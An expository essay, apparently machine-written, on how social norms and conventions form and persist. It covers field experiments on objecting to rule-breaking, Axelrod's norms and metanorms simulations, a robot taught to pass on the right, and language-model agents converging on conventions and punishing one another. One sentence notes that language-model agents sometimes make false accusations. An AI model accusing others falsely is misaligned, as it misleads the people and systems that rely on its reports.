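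Self-interest probably explains more of the gap than the researchers allow. Someone who objects on the escalator gets to walk on, while objecting to littering brings at most a slightly cleaner corridor. The researchers tried to limit this advantage by choosing short escalators with stairs alongside and avoiding the morning rush. Of the 23 escalator objectors they interviewed, 17 said they had wanted to uphold the rule and only 5 gave being in a hurry as their sole reason. But people annoyed at being stuck may also say that standing on the left is wrong. The researchers reply that if being directly affected were what mattered, the escalator would have bothered people more than the litter. This does not follow, because people can mind something a lot and still see no use in speaking up.

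According to the science news service idw, Bettina Rockenbach, Balafoutas and Nikiforakis had people drop either a coffee cup or a cup and a bag of rubbish at German railway stations. They also found that travellers did not punish the larger offence more. *The Psychologist* describes an international repeat of the littering experiment, in Zürich and other cities, in which people sometimes intervened but seldom where the surroundings were already dirty. Litter may therefore weaken the rule in two ways, by making littering look common and by making objections rarer. In the online experiment by Bergquist and colleagues, disapproval of littering also appeared to weaken as litter built up.

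A newcomer to the Athens metro would have trouble learning the rule against littering from other passengers' objections. If each act of littering has a 4% chance of drawing an objection, someone who watches ten has about a two in three chance of hearing none. For ten people blocking the escalator, that chance is about one in eight. A robot that judged how much passengers care by counting their objections would conclude that they care much more about the escalator. It would do better to ask passengers whether they mind, but not whether they would object, because 19% in the survey said they would confront a litterer, nearly five times the proportion who did so in the experiment.

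### When common behaviour and approval conflict

Experiments on conflict between the two parts often use the *dictator game*, in which one player, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Bicchieri and Xiao used it in *Do the Right Thing* (2009) to compare empirical and normative expectations. As Raihani and McAuliffe describe the procedure in *Dictator Game Giving* (2014), some dictators learned either that most others had given at least 40% of the money or that most had given 20% or less. Others learned what most dictators thought one should give. Another group received both kinds of information, which contradicted each other.

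Dictators split the money fairly more often after learning that fairness was common, or that others approved of it, than after learning the same about selfishness. Those who learned that others approved of fairness but acted selfishly split the money fairly about as often as those who learned that others acted fairly but approved of selfishness.

Bicchieri and Xiao then looked at the dictators' own beliefs. When the two kinds of information conflicted, dictators who expected others to be fair tended to be fair. Once the researchers accounted for this expectation, dictators' beliefs about what others approved of no longer predicted their choices. The paper's subtitle, "But Only if Others do so", refers to this result.

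The evidence does not fully support the subtitle. Dictators who mean to keep the money may assume that everyone else would do the same, in which case their choice explains their belief rather than the reverse. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* cautions that a correlation between expectations and behaviour does not show that changing the expectations would change the behaviour. Randomly assigning information avoids this problem, and in that test neither expectation had a clearly larger effect. It is also difficult to change one expectation without changing the other because, as *Experiments on norm focusing and losses in dictator games* notes, people tend to infer what others approve of from what is common.

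An experiment by Raihani and McAuliffe suggests that approval affects giving more than common behaviour does. They gave 1,200 people online a dollar each, to share with another person as they chose. Some read that most participants gave at least 20 cents, or at least 50, and others read "It is suggested that" they give one of these amounts. The suggestion made participants more likely to give the suggested amount, while the statement about what most people gave had no clear effect. However, the suggestion had no named source, so participants may have taken it as the experimenters' own wish. And about 43% of those who read only an irrelevant fact about the age of online workers gave at least half, so participants may already have expected others to be generous.

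Field studies reviewed by Raihani and McAuliffe show that telling people what others do can backfire. In an American forest, visitors were more likely to steal petrified wood when signs mentioned that many past visitors had taken some. In a study of 287 households, those that learned they used more energy than their neighbours cut back, but those that learned they used less began to use more. Adding a smiling or sad face next to the figures, to show approval or disapproval, prevented the increase. Announcing that a rule is widely broken may therefore do more harm than good unless the announcement also makes clear that people disapprove of breaking it.

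### From "common" to "approved"

In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (2024), Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues measured how far people infer approval from common behaviour. Across six studies, they asked 2,671 participants how much others approve of a behaviour and how moral it is. They then told participants that either 20% or 80% of people do it, and asked again. Participants raised both ratings after reading 80%, and lowered them by less after reading 20%.

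Participants revised their opinions more about fairness and conventions than about harming people or personal preferences. They also revised their beliefs about what others consider moral more than their own moral views. Participants responded to descriptions of a limited number of behaviours and reported their intentions, so the studies do not show that participants would act differently.

Deutchman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people inferred that common behaviour was approved of and that approved behaviour was common. By the age of four, children infer that people ought to do what is commonly done. In another study, adults judged both generous and selfish acts to be more moral when they were common than when they were rare.

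The word "normal" also mixes the two ideas. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality* (2016), asked separate groups of people for the average, the ideal and the normal amount of 20 things, such as hours of television in a day. People guessed that the average was about four hours but called about three normal. For 14 of the 20 items, the normal amount lay between the average and the ideal. The average had roughly twice as much influence as the ideal on what people called normal. Bear and Knobe chose items where they expected the average and the ideal to differ, so the study does not show how often the two differ in everyday life. In a later experiment, they taught people about an invented category, and people again combined the usual and the ideal into a single idea of what was normal.

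"Is that normal here?" is a poor question for a newcomer to ask, because a yes could mean that everyone does it, that everyone approves of it, or both. The newcomer would learn more by asking "Do most people do this?" and "Would anyone mind if I didn't?"

### An error, or a sound use of weak evidence?

What people ought to do doesn't follow logically from what they do. Most café customers take milk, for example, but nobody requires it. Deutchman and colleagues' participants, however, were mostly guessing what others approve of rather than making a logical claim. Common behaviour is evidence of what others approve of if people do what others demand more often than they do other things.

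The fact that a behaviour is common is weaker evidence that people demand it when they often have other reasons to do what they do. Suppose that 80% of the behaviours people demand are common, and 10% of the rest. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that others demand a behaviour should raise that to 89% on learning that it is common, or lower it to 18% on learning that it is rare. If 50% of the behaviours that nobody demands are common, the figures are 62% and 29%.

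On this view, participants were right to revise their opinions about personal preferences less, since people's own tastes already explain what they choose. It was also reasonable to revise their opinions about harm less, since most people already have a firm idea of what others think about it. Responding more strongly to 80% than to 20% can also be reasonable, as the first set of figures shows, though participants may only have found 80% more surprising.

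The inference is harder to defend when people move from what is common to what is right. If most people keep the money, that may show that nobody will object when a dictator does the same, but it hardly makes keeping it more admirable. Participants revised their own moral judgments less than their estimates of other people's judgments, so they seem to have partly kept the two questions separate.

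People can also be wrong about what is common. The drivers in the hospital car park had not seen anyone drop the litter on the floor. They inferred that many people had littered, but a few researchers had put it there. A clean floor can mislead too, because cleaners may have swept it.

A newcomer should treat common behaviour as stronger evidence of a rule when the behaviour is a nuisance to the person doing it. People drink coffee with milk because they like it, but one likely reason they carry an empty bottle through a station instead of dropping it is that others would mind. Over the four days of their experiment in Athens, Balafoutas and Nikiforakis saw nobody litter apart from their own team. A newcomer who took the passengers' restraint as a sign of a strong rule would have judged their opinions more accurately than one who waited to hear an objection.

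## Passing on one side: robots that share a regularity without enforcing it

Unlike a passenger with an empty bottle, two people who meet in a corridor each have their own reason to do what the other expects, whether or not anyone would mind if they didn't.

### The passing game

Suppose two people walk towards each other, and each can keep to their own right or left. If both keep right or both keep left, they pass and each scores 1. If one keeps right and the other left, they end up face to face and each scores 0.

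Let *p* be the share of walkers who keep right. A walker who meets others at random scores *p* on average by keeping right and 1 − *p* by keeping left, so keeping right is better when *p* is more than one half. If 70% keep right, a walker averages 0.7 by keeping right and 0.3 by keeping left. Those who keep left therefore do better to switch, and each switch increases the advantage of keeping right, until everyone does it. If a small majority had kept left at the start, everyone would have ended up keeping left, and nobody would have been worse off.

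This is a convention in Lewis's sense, and it needs no sanctions because anyone who deviates does worse as a direct result. In a corridor with 100 regular users, the only one who keeps left scores 0 at every meeting. Each of the others scores 0 only when they meet that user, about one time in 99. A newcomer can learn the convention from a few awkward meetings, without anyone objecting.

The escalator rule in the Athens metro looks similar but works differently. A passenger who wants to stand does equally well on either side, and a wrong choice delays only the people behind. Unless they object, the rule depends on the passenger's goodwill. In *Engineering the emergence of norms*, Haynes, Luck and colleagues point out that a convention can turn into a social norm if people begin to punish those who depart from it. Walkers in a corridor may well scold somebody for keeping to the wrong side,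 but the convention there would work without the scolding.

### Which side pedestrians choose

Real pedestrians favour one side, and the side varies between countries. According to *Collective Information Processing and Pattern Formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (2010), lanes of walkers in continental Europe form more often on the right, while people in Japan and Korea reportedly walk on the left.

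*Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues, 2009) measured pedestrians' preference for passing on one side in a corridor 1.75 metres wide at a hospital in Bordeaux. Cameras tracked the shoulders of forty volunteers as they walked up and down alone, past a person standing in the middle, or towards another walker. The volunteers slightly favoured the right when they passed somebody standing still, and the preference was significantly stronger when both people were moving.

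Mutual adjustment can strengthen a weak preference. Suppose each walker tries the right 60% of the time, and pairs that mismatch try again until they match. On any attempt, both choose the right with probability 0.36 and both choose the left with probability 0.16, so about 69% of pairs end up passing on the right.

Moussaïd and colleagues put the reactions they had measured, with a small bias to the right, into a computer model of a street. The simulated walkers separated into two lanes, as did the 2,670 pedestrians the researchers tracked in a Bordeaux pedestrian zone. When few people were about, walkers spread almost evenly across the street.

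The researchers interpret the preference as a convention that grew out of a chance majority. They point out that the preferred side does not follow the direction of car traffic, since pedestrians in some parts of Britain keep right. The explanation is plausible, but the corridor experiment could not test it because the volunteers already had their habits. The researchers suggest looking at crowded places without cars. The experiment also measured only what people did, so it cannot show whether the volunteers would have minded a partner who went left.

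### A robot that keeps right

Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) described a robot that learned the same habit of passing on one side. In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they noted that earlier attempts to imitate pedestrians' paths had trouble because the paths vary from person to person, and even from one run to the next. They thought it would be easier to specify what a robot should not do.

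The researchers started with a program that learned to avoid collisions in simulation. At each step, the simulated agent received its own speed and distance to its goal, and the position, velocity and size of the agents around it, but not their goals. It gained reward for reaching its goal and lost some for hitting another agent or coming too close. A neural network learned to estimate how soon the agent would arrive from any situation, and the agent chose the velocity that led to the best estimate. All the agents used the same network, so each one learned to avoid others that were avoiding it in the same way.

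The agents developed a convention of sorts. When two of them swapped places in a symmetrical test, each passed on the right, although nobody had programmed them to and they could not communicate. But agents of different sizes and speeds passed on the left. The side also depended largely on the network's starting values and the random situations that came up in training.

To get the human convention, Chen and colleagues slightly reduced an agent's reward whenever another agent was in one of several zones around it and moving in a particular way. One zone reached from one to four metres ahead and two metres to the right. The agent lost reward if another came towards it there, so it did better to move right early and keep the other agent on its left. Another zone, ahead and to the left, discouraged overtaking on the right, and a third dealt with crossing paths. Mirroring the zones produced a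 left-handed version.

In the passing game, a small penalty is enough to shift an evenly divided population to keeping right. If every pass on the left carries a penalty *f*, keeping left scores 1 − *p* − *f*, where *p* is the share of robots that keep right. Keeping right is then better once *p* exceeds (1 − *f*)/2, which is 40% when *f* is 0.2.

Chen and colleagues tested the results on 200 random situations. The table gives the percentage of two-agent encounters that followed the right-handed rule, and the average time lost compared with going straight to the goal:

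| Method | Passing | Crossing | Overtaking | Seconds lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed geometric rule | 55 | 49 | 50 | 0.46 |
| Learned, no side penalty | 90 | 68 | 37 | 0.27 |
| Learned, left-handed penalty | 2 | 15 | 14 | 0.30 |
| Learned, right-handed penalty | 98 | 85 | 83 | 0.31 |

Without the penalty, the agents already passed on the right 90% of the time, but they usually also overtook on the right, which mixes the two human systems. The right-handed penalty made them consistent and added about 0.04 seconds to each trip. They still broke the rule when following it would have meant too long a detour. With four agents at once, the figures for the right-handed agents fell to 88%, 71% and 70%.

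The researchers then put the right-handed version on a wheeled robot in a university building. It drove to ten random destinations at walking speed, and about ten people a minute, students and tourists going about their day, came within two metres of it. A safety driver walked behind and never had to intervene. Chen and colleagues report that the robot generally passed on the right and overtook on the left, though they give no count.

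The penalty resembles a sanction, but it came from a formula and applied only during training. After training, the robot could not learn from a complaint. In Tokyo, it would keep passing on the right until an engineer installed the left-handed version.

*Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of deep reinforcement learning for this purpose, cites systems that predict the paths of people in a crowd, learn about the social context while operating, or combine reinforcement learning with a language model and a human in the loop.

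### Machines that settle on a convention by themselves

Chen and colleagues knew which convention they wanted, but designers sometimes can't know. *On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997) gives the example of factory robots that have been running for five years when a new set of parts arrives. The robots can assemble the parts with either of two attachments, but if two robots choose different ones, their pieces do not fit together without an expensive conversion. Nobody could have written a rule about the attachments when the robots were built, because the attachments did not exist yet.

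Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a rule that works for any pair of options. Each agent adds up its score for each option and switches if the other option has the higher total. They scored a match as 1 and a mismatch as −1, which leaves the threshold at one half. A robot with three matches and five mismatches on one attachment has a total of −2, so it switches to an attachment it has never tried, which has a total of 0.

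They proved that, under certain conditions, agents following this rule eventually all choose the same option and never leave it. In 3,010 of 4,000 simulated trials with 100 agents, more than 85% of the agents agreed after 800 encounters, an average of only 16 per agent. More information did not always help. When agents forgot their past scores each time they switched options, the number of successful trials rose to 3,298, because old scores reflect what the others used to do.

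The rule did far worse in the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by exploiting a partner who cooperates. Two cooperators scored 1 each, while an exploiter scored 3 and the victim lost 3. In theory the agents would still end up cooperating, but in the simulations this took so long that Shoham and Tennenholtz considered the rule useless for most practical applications. Standing in line is more like this game than the passing game, because the person who cuts in gains at the others' expense. Agents that learn only from their own scores would therefore be slow to learn to wait their turn, though they can quickly agree on where to queue.

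In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, Sen and Airiau also had agents learn from repeated encounters with many partners. They studied which side of the road to drive on and who gives way when two drivers reach an intersection together, as *Emergence of norms in interactions with complex rewards* (2022) describes. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues later obtained rules of the road in simulation by rewarding traffic flow, without programming the rules in.

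### Language models that agree on a letter

Language-model agents can form conventions too. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random. Each agent chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if its partner chose the same letter and losing 50 if not. It could see its last five encounters. Its instructions were to maximise its own points, and they did not mention that it belonged to a larger group.

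The researchers tested four models, all now old. Every population settled on a single letter, and three of the four models did so within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. Agreement required little sophistication. In an example with two letters, agents almost always kept a letter that had just matched (99.4%) and switched after a mismatch (97.3%). A simple mathematical model of agents that remember and guess words produced much the same curve.

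Some letters also became the consensus much more often than others, even when individual agents started with no preference. Given only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from half. By its third encounter it chose M 56.3% of the time, because the model did not treat mirror-image histories alike. After an agent had played M against Q and then Q against M, it chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. As more agents chose M, M matched more often, and the small bias grew into a consensus. Testing agents one at a time, before they had any history, would have missed this.

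Ashery and colleagues also introduced agents that always used the other letter. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% has been enough to overturn a convention. A minority can succeed because people see only a sample of the others. If 25% are committed and everyone else follows the majority of their last five partners, about 10% of those others will see a majority for the new option at any time, and when they switch they add to its numbers. Among the language models, however, the necessary minority ranged from 2%, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was already in use. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. Sampling could hardly explain a threshold of 2%, so the uncommitted agents in that case must already have been leaning towards the alternative.

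### A pedestrian and a car

Choosing a side to pass on is easy because nobody minds which side is chosen, but at a crossing somebody has to go second. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied crossings with a computer game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car. Their paths cross, and they can change only their speed. Each player starts with 50 points and loses about 17 for every second spent speeding up or slowing down. Whoever crosses first gains 50. After a collision, the car scores −100 and the pedestrian −150.

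If the car speeds up for one second and the pedestrian walks on steadily, the car ends with about 83 points and the pedestrian with 50. A pedestrian who races a car that is already speeding up risks a score of −150. An expectation that the car goes first can therefore sustain itself, like a convention about which side to pass on, even though the pedestrian would rather go first.

The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people and compared high-scoring games with low-scoring ones and collisions. They identified three principles:

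- *Outcome predictability*: it becomes clear early who will go first. A neural network estimated the probabilities *p* of three outcomes (pedestrian first, car first, collision), and the researchers calculated the uncertainty as −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. This is 1.58 when all three are equally likely and 0.57 when one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each.
- *Value alignment*: one player presses ahead while the other gives way. The researchers converted each player's movement into an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (yielding), and in the best games the two angles soon added up to about 90°.
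- *Advantage awareness*: the player who starts closer or faster tends to go first. When neither had an advantage, the car went first more often.

Yang and colleagues then wrote these principles into the instructions for five small language models. They tested the models on 6,924 moments from the recorded games. In each test, the model controlled one player for two seconds while the other player's recorded movements replayed. With plain instructions, three of the five models had a higher estimated collision risk than the human players but did not go first any more often. With the principles, none of the five had a higher estimated collision risk than the human players.

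The language models were too slow to play live. The researchers therefore trained small, fast networks to copy the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under four sets of instructions. Twenty-four new participants played 72 games each against these networks, believing that they were playing one another or a simple program. This is how the network trained on the principles compared with the alternatives:

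| Compared with | Combined score of both players | Machine's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | nearly 4 times as high | about 2.5 times as high |
| Instructions to predict the human's next move | 51% higher | 9% higher |
| Instructions to fear collisions | 12% higher | 11% higher |
| Two people playing each other | 43% higher | 24% higher |

The comparison with plain instructions makes the principles look good partly because the model given plain instructions played poorly. Telling the model to fear collisions was enough to produce most of the improvement. The model with the principles also received running measurements of uncertainty and yielding, and concrete advice such as when to speed up, so some of its advantage may come from the extra information. Still, its human partners averaged 68 points, more than with any of the other networks, so it did not win at their expense.

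When the networks played each other, those trained on human games scored lower than the one trained on the principles. The network trained only on the best human games did worse than those trained on a wider range, probably because its training games didn't include recoveries from a bad start. Advantage awareness mattered most when a network played a copy of itself. Two identical players need some difference between them to settle who goes first. Otherwise, both may wait or both may go.

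Yang and colleagues call their principles social norms, but they found them by looking at which games scored well, without asking the players how the other player ought to have acted. Their measure of yielding depends only on speed and distance, so it can't distinguish a pedestrian who slows down out of fear from one who slows down out of courtesy. One piece of advice was that the car could be more assertive because it loses less in a collision, while the pedestrian should be more willing to yield. That may prevent collisions in the game, but many pedestrians would object to it as a rule for the street.

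### Objections that have no effect

None of these systems can receive an objection. Chen's robot receives only positions, velocities and sizes, so it can't distinguish a pedestrian who shouts "Other side!" from a silent one who moves in the same way. The agents in the crossing game use positions, speeds and measures derived from them, and can output only a speed. Ashery's agents receive only letters and points.

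This hardly matters in the passing game as long as a mismatch is equally bad for both sides. With a heavy delivery robot, the effects might be unequal. If people always jump out of its way, the robot gets through just as quickly on the left as on the right, and a mismatch inconveniences only the people. The robot then has no reason of its own to keep right, and only people's complaints could give it one.

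These machines also don't object when another breaks the pattern. When another robot comes down the wrong side, Chen's robot can only steer around it, which doesn't discourage the other from doing it again. The language-model agents had no way to rebuke the few that kept naming the wrong letter. They could only lose points or switch to that letter, and in some populations one such agent was enough to make all the others switch.

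## Axelrod's norms game: why anyone would punish

Suppose Chen's robot could tell another machine that it was on the wrong side of the corridor. Sending the message would delay the robot by a second or two and benefit everyone who used the corridor. A robot built only to reach its goal quickly would do better to steer around the offender and let others complain. Keeping right doesn't raise this problem, because each walker gains by doing it. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, people who punish provide a public good, and those who obey the rule but never punish can exploit them. Theorists call this the *second-order free-rider problem*.

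The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated the problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). He defined a norm as existing to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and often punish those they see acting otherwise. So a norm needs both common behaviour and punishment, and both come in degrees.

### The norms game

Twenty agents play in rounds, and each gets one chance per round to cheat. Before each chance, the program draws a number *S* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. *S* is the probability that any given other agent will see the cheating, and the agent knows *S* before deciding whether to cheat.

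Each agent has two traits. It cheats whenever its *boldness* is greater than *S*. Its *vengefulness* is the probability that it punishes a cheat it has seen. Both traits take one of eight values (0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1), which the program assigns at random at the start. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, list the payoffs:

| Payoff | Points | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
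| Temptation | +3 | The cheat |
| Hurt | −1 | Each of the other 19 agents |
| Punishment | −9 | The cheat, once for every agent that punishes |
| Enforcement | −2 | The punisher, each time it punishes |

One act of cheating therefore lowers the group's total score by 16 points. If everybody cheats in every round and nobody punishes, each agent loses 16 points a round, whereas they all stay at zero if nobody cheats.

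After four rounds the agents reproduce. Those that scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Axelrod kept the population at 20 but did not say how, so Galan and Izquierdo added or removed agents at random. The program stores each trait as three binary digits, and each digit has a 1% chance of flipping when an agent reproduces. With 120 digits in the population, about one flips per generation.

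Axelrod's agents do not learn, unlike those in later simulations that learn to punish by reinforcement. An agent that loses 90 points to punishers in one round cheats just as readily in the next. Punishment affects later behaviour only by reducing how many copies the cheat leaves.

### When cheating stops paying

If the other agents all have vengefulness *V*, a cheat can expect to score

3 − 9 × 19 × *S* × *V* = 3 − 171*SV*.

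When *S* is one half, this falls below zero once *V* exceeds 3/85.5, or about 3.5%. So players lose by cheating, on average, when each observer punishes more than about one in every 28 cheats it sees.

The threshold is slightly higher for relative scores, which are what count for reproduction. A cheat gains 3 points and each of the others loses 1, so the cheat is 4 points ahead before any punishment. The others also lose an average of 2*SV* points each by punishing. The cheat therefore stays ahead until 169*SV* reaches 4, which happens at a vengefulness of 4.7% when *S* is one half.

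Either way, very little vengefulness is enough to deter cheating. The difficulty is keeping even that much in the population.

### Why vengefulness declines

In a population where everybody always cheats and only one agent punishes, the punisher sees on average half of the others' 19 acts of cheating in each round, and loses 19 points by punishing them. The others lose 85.5 points between them, or 4.5 each. The punisher therefore falls 14.5 points behind each of them per round, or 58 over a generation, so it almost certainly leaves no copies.

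The disadvantage is smaller when cheating is rare. If every agent has a boldness of 1/7, an agent that punishes everything it sees falls only about 0.3 points behind per round. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, make the more general point that punishers lose less ground as violators become rarer. But punishers still lose some ground, and agents that never punish get the same protection without that loss.

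Punishing can benefit the punisher when there are very few cheats. Galan and Izquierdo describe a population in which two agents always cheat, the other 18 never do, and nobody punishes. If one of the cheats starts punishing the other, it becomes the top scorer, because it loses 2 points each time it punishes and its only rival loses 9. It gets ahead by setting back a competitor, which stops working once there are many cheats to punish.

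Axelrod ran the game five times, for 100 generations each. According to *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, two runs ended with nearly everyone cheating and almost no vengefulness, and the other three ended with little cheating and various levels of vengefulness. In Axelrod's account, boldness fell at first because many agents were vengeful. Vengefulness then became rare because punishing others lowered an agent's own score, boldness rose again, and the norm collapsed.

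### Punishing those who fail to punish

Axelrod then added a *metanorm*, a rule about how to respond when somebody breaks another rule. Agents now also punish those who see cheating and let it pass, which is called *second-order enforcement*. Each of the 18 agents other than the cheat and the lenient witness has the same probability *S* of noticing the leniency. An agent that punishes it loses 2 points, and the witness loses 9. Each agent uses the same vengefulness value for both kinds of punishment.

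The metanorm gives agents a selfish reason to punish. If the others are all fully vengeful and *S* is one half, a witness that lets a cheat off can expect to lose 18 × ½ × 9 = 81 points, but it would lose only 2 by punishing the cheat. The norm became established in all five of Axelrod's runs. Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent cheating if the starting conditions are favourable enough. The starting conditions matter because a lone punisher among cheats does even worse than it would without the metanorm, as it also loses points by punishing the lenient witnesses.

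### What happened in longer runs

Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt both games and ran each 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. Without the metanorm, the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had expected. With the metanorm, the norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations but usually collapsed in the long run.

The metanorm's success eventually undermines it. If everybody is fully vengeful, agents gain by cheating only when *S* is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. The little cheating that remains is then hard to see, and so is the leniency of anyone who sees it and doesn't punish it. When *S* is 1%, a lenient witness can expect to lose 18 × 0.01 × 9 = 1.6 points, less than the 2 points it would lose by punishing. Lenient agents therefore score higher and multiply, which makes leniency even safer, and eventually agents gain by cheating again.

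Cheating can also stop altogether for a while. Vengefulness then doesn't affect anyone's score, so its average level can drift down by chance. When somebody cheats again, there may be too few punishers to stop cheating from spreading.

This complicates Hadfield and Weingast's point about threats that work perfectly, because in Axelrod's game nothing keeps agents ready to punish unless some cheat now and then. Something similar could happen to delivery robots if their maker kept copying the versions with the fastest delivery times. Versions that never paused to object would have a slight advantage, and the maker might not notice that the robots had lost their readiness to object until a violator turned up.

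Galan and Izquierdo also varied the settings of the metanorms game, in 1,000 runs of up to 200,000 generations:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate cut to a tenth | The norm collapses sooner and recovers less often |
| Both second-order payoffs cut to a tenth | The norm collapses quickly and stays that way |
| Temptation raised from 3 to 10 | The norm holds in almost all runs |
| Agents compete in random pairs, and the higher scorer of each pair reproduces | The norm collapses quickly, almost for good |

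The most surprising result is that vengefulness stays high when cheating is worth more. Fully vengeful agents still cheat when the chance of being seen is as high as 6.5%, so more of the cheating is visible and lenient witnesses are easier to catch. Mutations help in a similar way, because they keep producing cheats for the others to punish.

The second-order payoffs matter because Axelrod's were extreme. An agent can gain 3 points a round by cheating, but it can lose up to 171 when others punish its cheating and up to 3,078 when others punish its leniency. Galan and Izquierdo consider the smaller payoffs more realistic. They quote Yamagishi and Takahashi's observation that people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom at those who don't complain about the lateness.

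A million human generations would last about 25 million years, and no society keeps the same rules and payoffs for that long. Galan and Izquierdo reply that nobody knows how much real time a step in the model represents. Their stronger evidence, which doesn't depend on long runs, is that the norm collapses quickly under some equally reasonable settings.

The metanorm also depends on Axelrod's decision to use one trait for punishing both cheats and the witnesses who let them off. If the traits were separate, an agent could punish cheats, and so avoid punishment for leniency, without losing payoff by punishing lenient witnesses. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* concludes that the willingness to punish leniency would then evolve away. Axelrod's model therefore moves the free-rider problem from punishing cheats to punishing lenient witnesses, where it solves the problem by assumption.

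### Other reasons to punish

The agents in the metanorms game have little reason to punish cheats except to avoid punishment themselves. People have other motives. Galan and Izquierdo mention research suggesting that people enjoy punishing wrongdoers, which would make up for some of what they lose by doing it. But *Human and nonhuman norms* reports considerable disagreement over whether people will punish at a loss to themselves outside economic games and in non-Western societies. The Athens passengers who minded littering but kept quiet are a reason to doubt that people will do so in everyday life.

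People can also share the burden of punishing. According to *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*, field research finds that they tend to coordinate punishment, and someone who punishes only when others are willing to join in avoids most of the burden. Axelrod's agents cannot share it, because each decides alone and loses 2 points for punishing a cheat, however many others punish the same one.

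Punishing someone can benefit the punisher later, through reputation. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) analyses communities in which people decide how to treat others by their reputations. Under some of the rules it studies, a person who punishes somebody with a bad reputation keeps a good one. These rules can sustain cooperation even when the recipient of help gains only modestly more than the helper loses, provided that punishers don't lose too much by punishing. Some more permissive rules without punishment work only if the recipient gains more than twice what the helper loses.

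Reputation may be easier to arrange for a robot than a taste for punishment. For example, other machines could give way more readily to a robot that had reported a blocked door. They would need a reliable record of which robot had reported what, but language-model agents sometimes make false accusations.

### Punishment can stabilise almost any rule

In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published a model in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's main strategies. *Easy-going cooperators* always cooperate and never punish, while *reluctant cooperators* defect until somebody punishes them. *Cooperator-punishers* cooperate and punish defectors. *Moralists* also punish those who fail to punish defectors, and those who fail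 to punish these non-punishers.

Moralists can uphold almost any rule, because punishment can make obeying worthwhile whether or not the rule is useful. For example, 20 delivery robots could have a rule that each must turn in a full circle before entering a lift, which takes five seconds and helps nobody. If each of the other 19 robots would hold up an offender for one second, skipping the turn would save 5 seconds and lose 19. A robot that let offenders pass would also be held up, so it would not gain by refusing to punish.

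The same calculation makes it hard for new rules to take hold. If only three of the robots enforced the turn, a robot that skipped it would save five seconds and lose three. The model explains how a rule can last once most members enforce it, but not how so many began enforcing it. The model also implies that strict enforcement is poor evidence that a rule is useful. A robot new to the lift would be wise to turn in a circle, but its designers should not conclude that the turn prevents accidents.

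In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) tested whether people would enforce a harmful rule. Subjects in groups of four could keep their money or put some into a common pot. Each unit in the pot paid every member 0.2 units, so the group got back only 0.8. Without punishment, subjects contributed an average of 0.7 units per round. When they could pay to reduce one another's earnings, they contributed 3.4, and each ended up 10.8 units poorer on average over the whole experiment. In another version, the group broke even on contributions, and punishment raised them from 1.6 units to 5.6. Across the two versions with punishment, 72% of subjects punished at least once.

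The researchers reshuffled the players' labels every round, so it was hard to retaliate or build a reputation. Subjects mostly said they had punished for the sake of fairness or to raise contributions. The researchers also described the harmful version to other people, more than half of whom rated contributing nothing as "very inappropriate".

The experiment supports part of Boyd and Richerson's result, since people did punish to uphold a rule that made their group poorer. But the rule was hardly arbitrary. Contributing to a common fund usually helps, and subjects probably brought the habit with them. An arbitrary rule, such as turning in circles before entering a lift, would be a harder test. Abbink and colleagues also acknowledge that some subjects may have personally believed that contributing was morally right, whatever the rest of the group thought.

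*Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which harmful norms are as likely to evolve as beneficial ones. The important condition is that individuals must give something up to follow the norm, whether or not the group benefits.

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues gave Boyd and Richerson's strategies to eight language-model agents that met in a simulated café or pub and split the bill. Each agent ordered a cheap or an expensive meal and could then scold those who had ordered the expensive one. Agents sometimes copied the strategy of a better-off agent, and punishment helped cooperation spread. But the researchers had written the strategies into the agents' instructions, so the experiment cannot show whether the agents would have punished others without being told to.

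In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024), GPT-4 agents played a version of Axelrod's game with levels of boldness and vengefulness written into their instructions. In one discussion, an agent that had not cheated punished one that had, and another cheat punished the punisher. The other agents regarded punishing anyone when everybody was cheating as disruptive. The paper calls this a kind of metanorm that emerged naturally, but it is the reverse of Axelrod's because it protects cheats from punishment. This is only one episode, but it fits Boyd and Richerson's warning that enforcement can support a bad rule as well as a good one.

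### Norms that need no punishment

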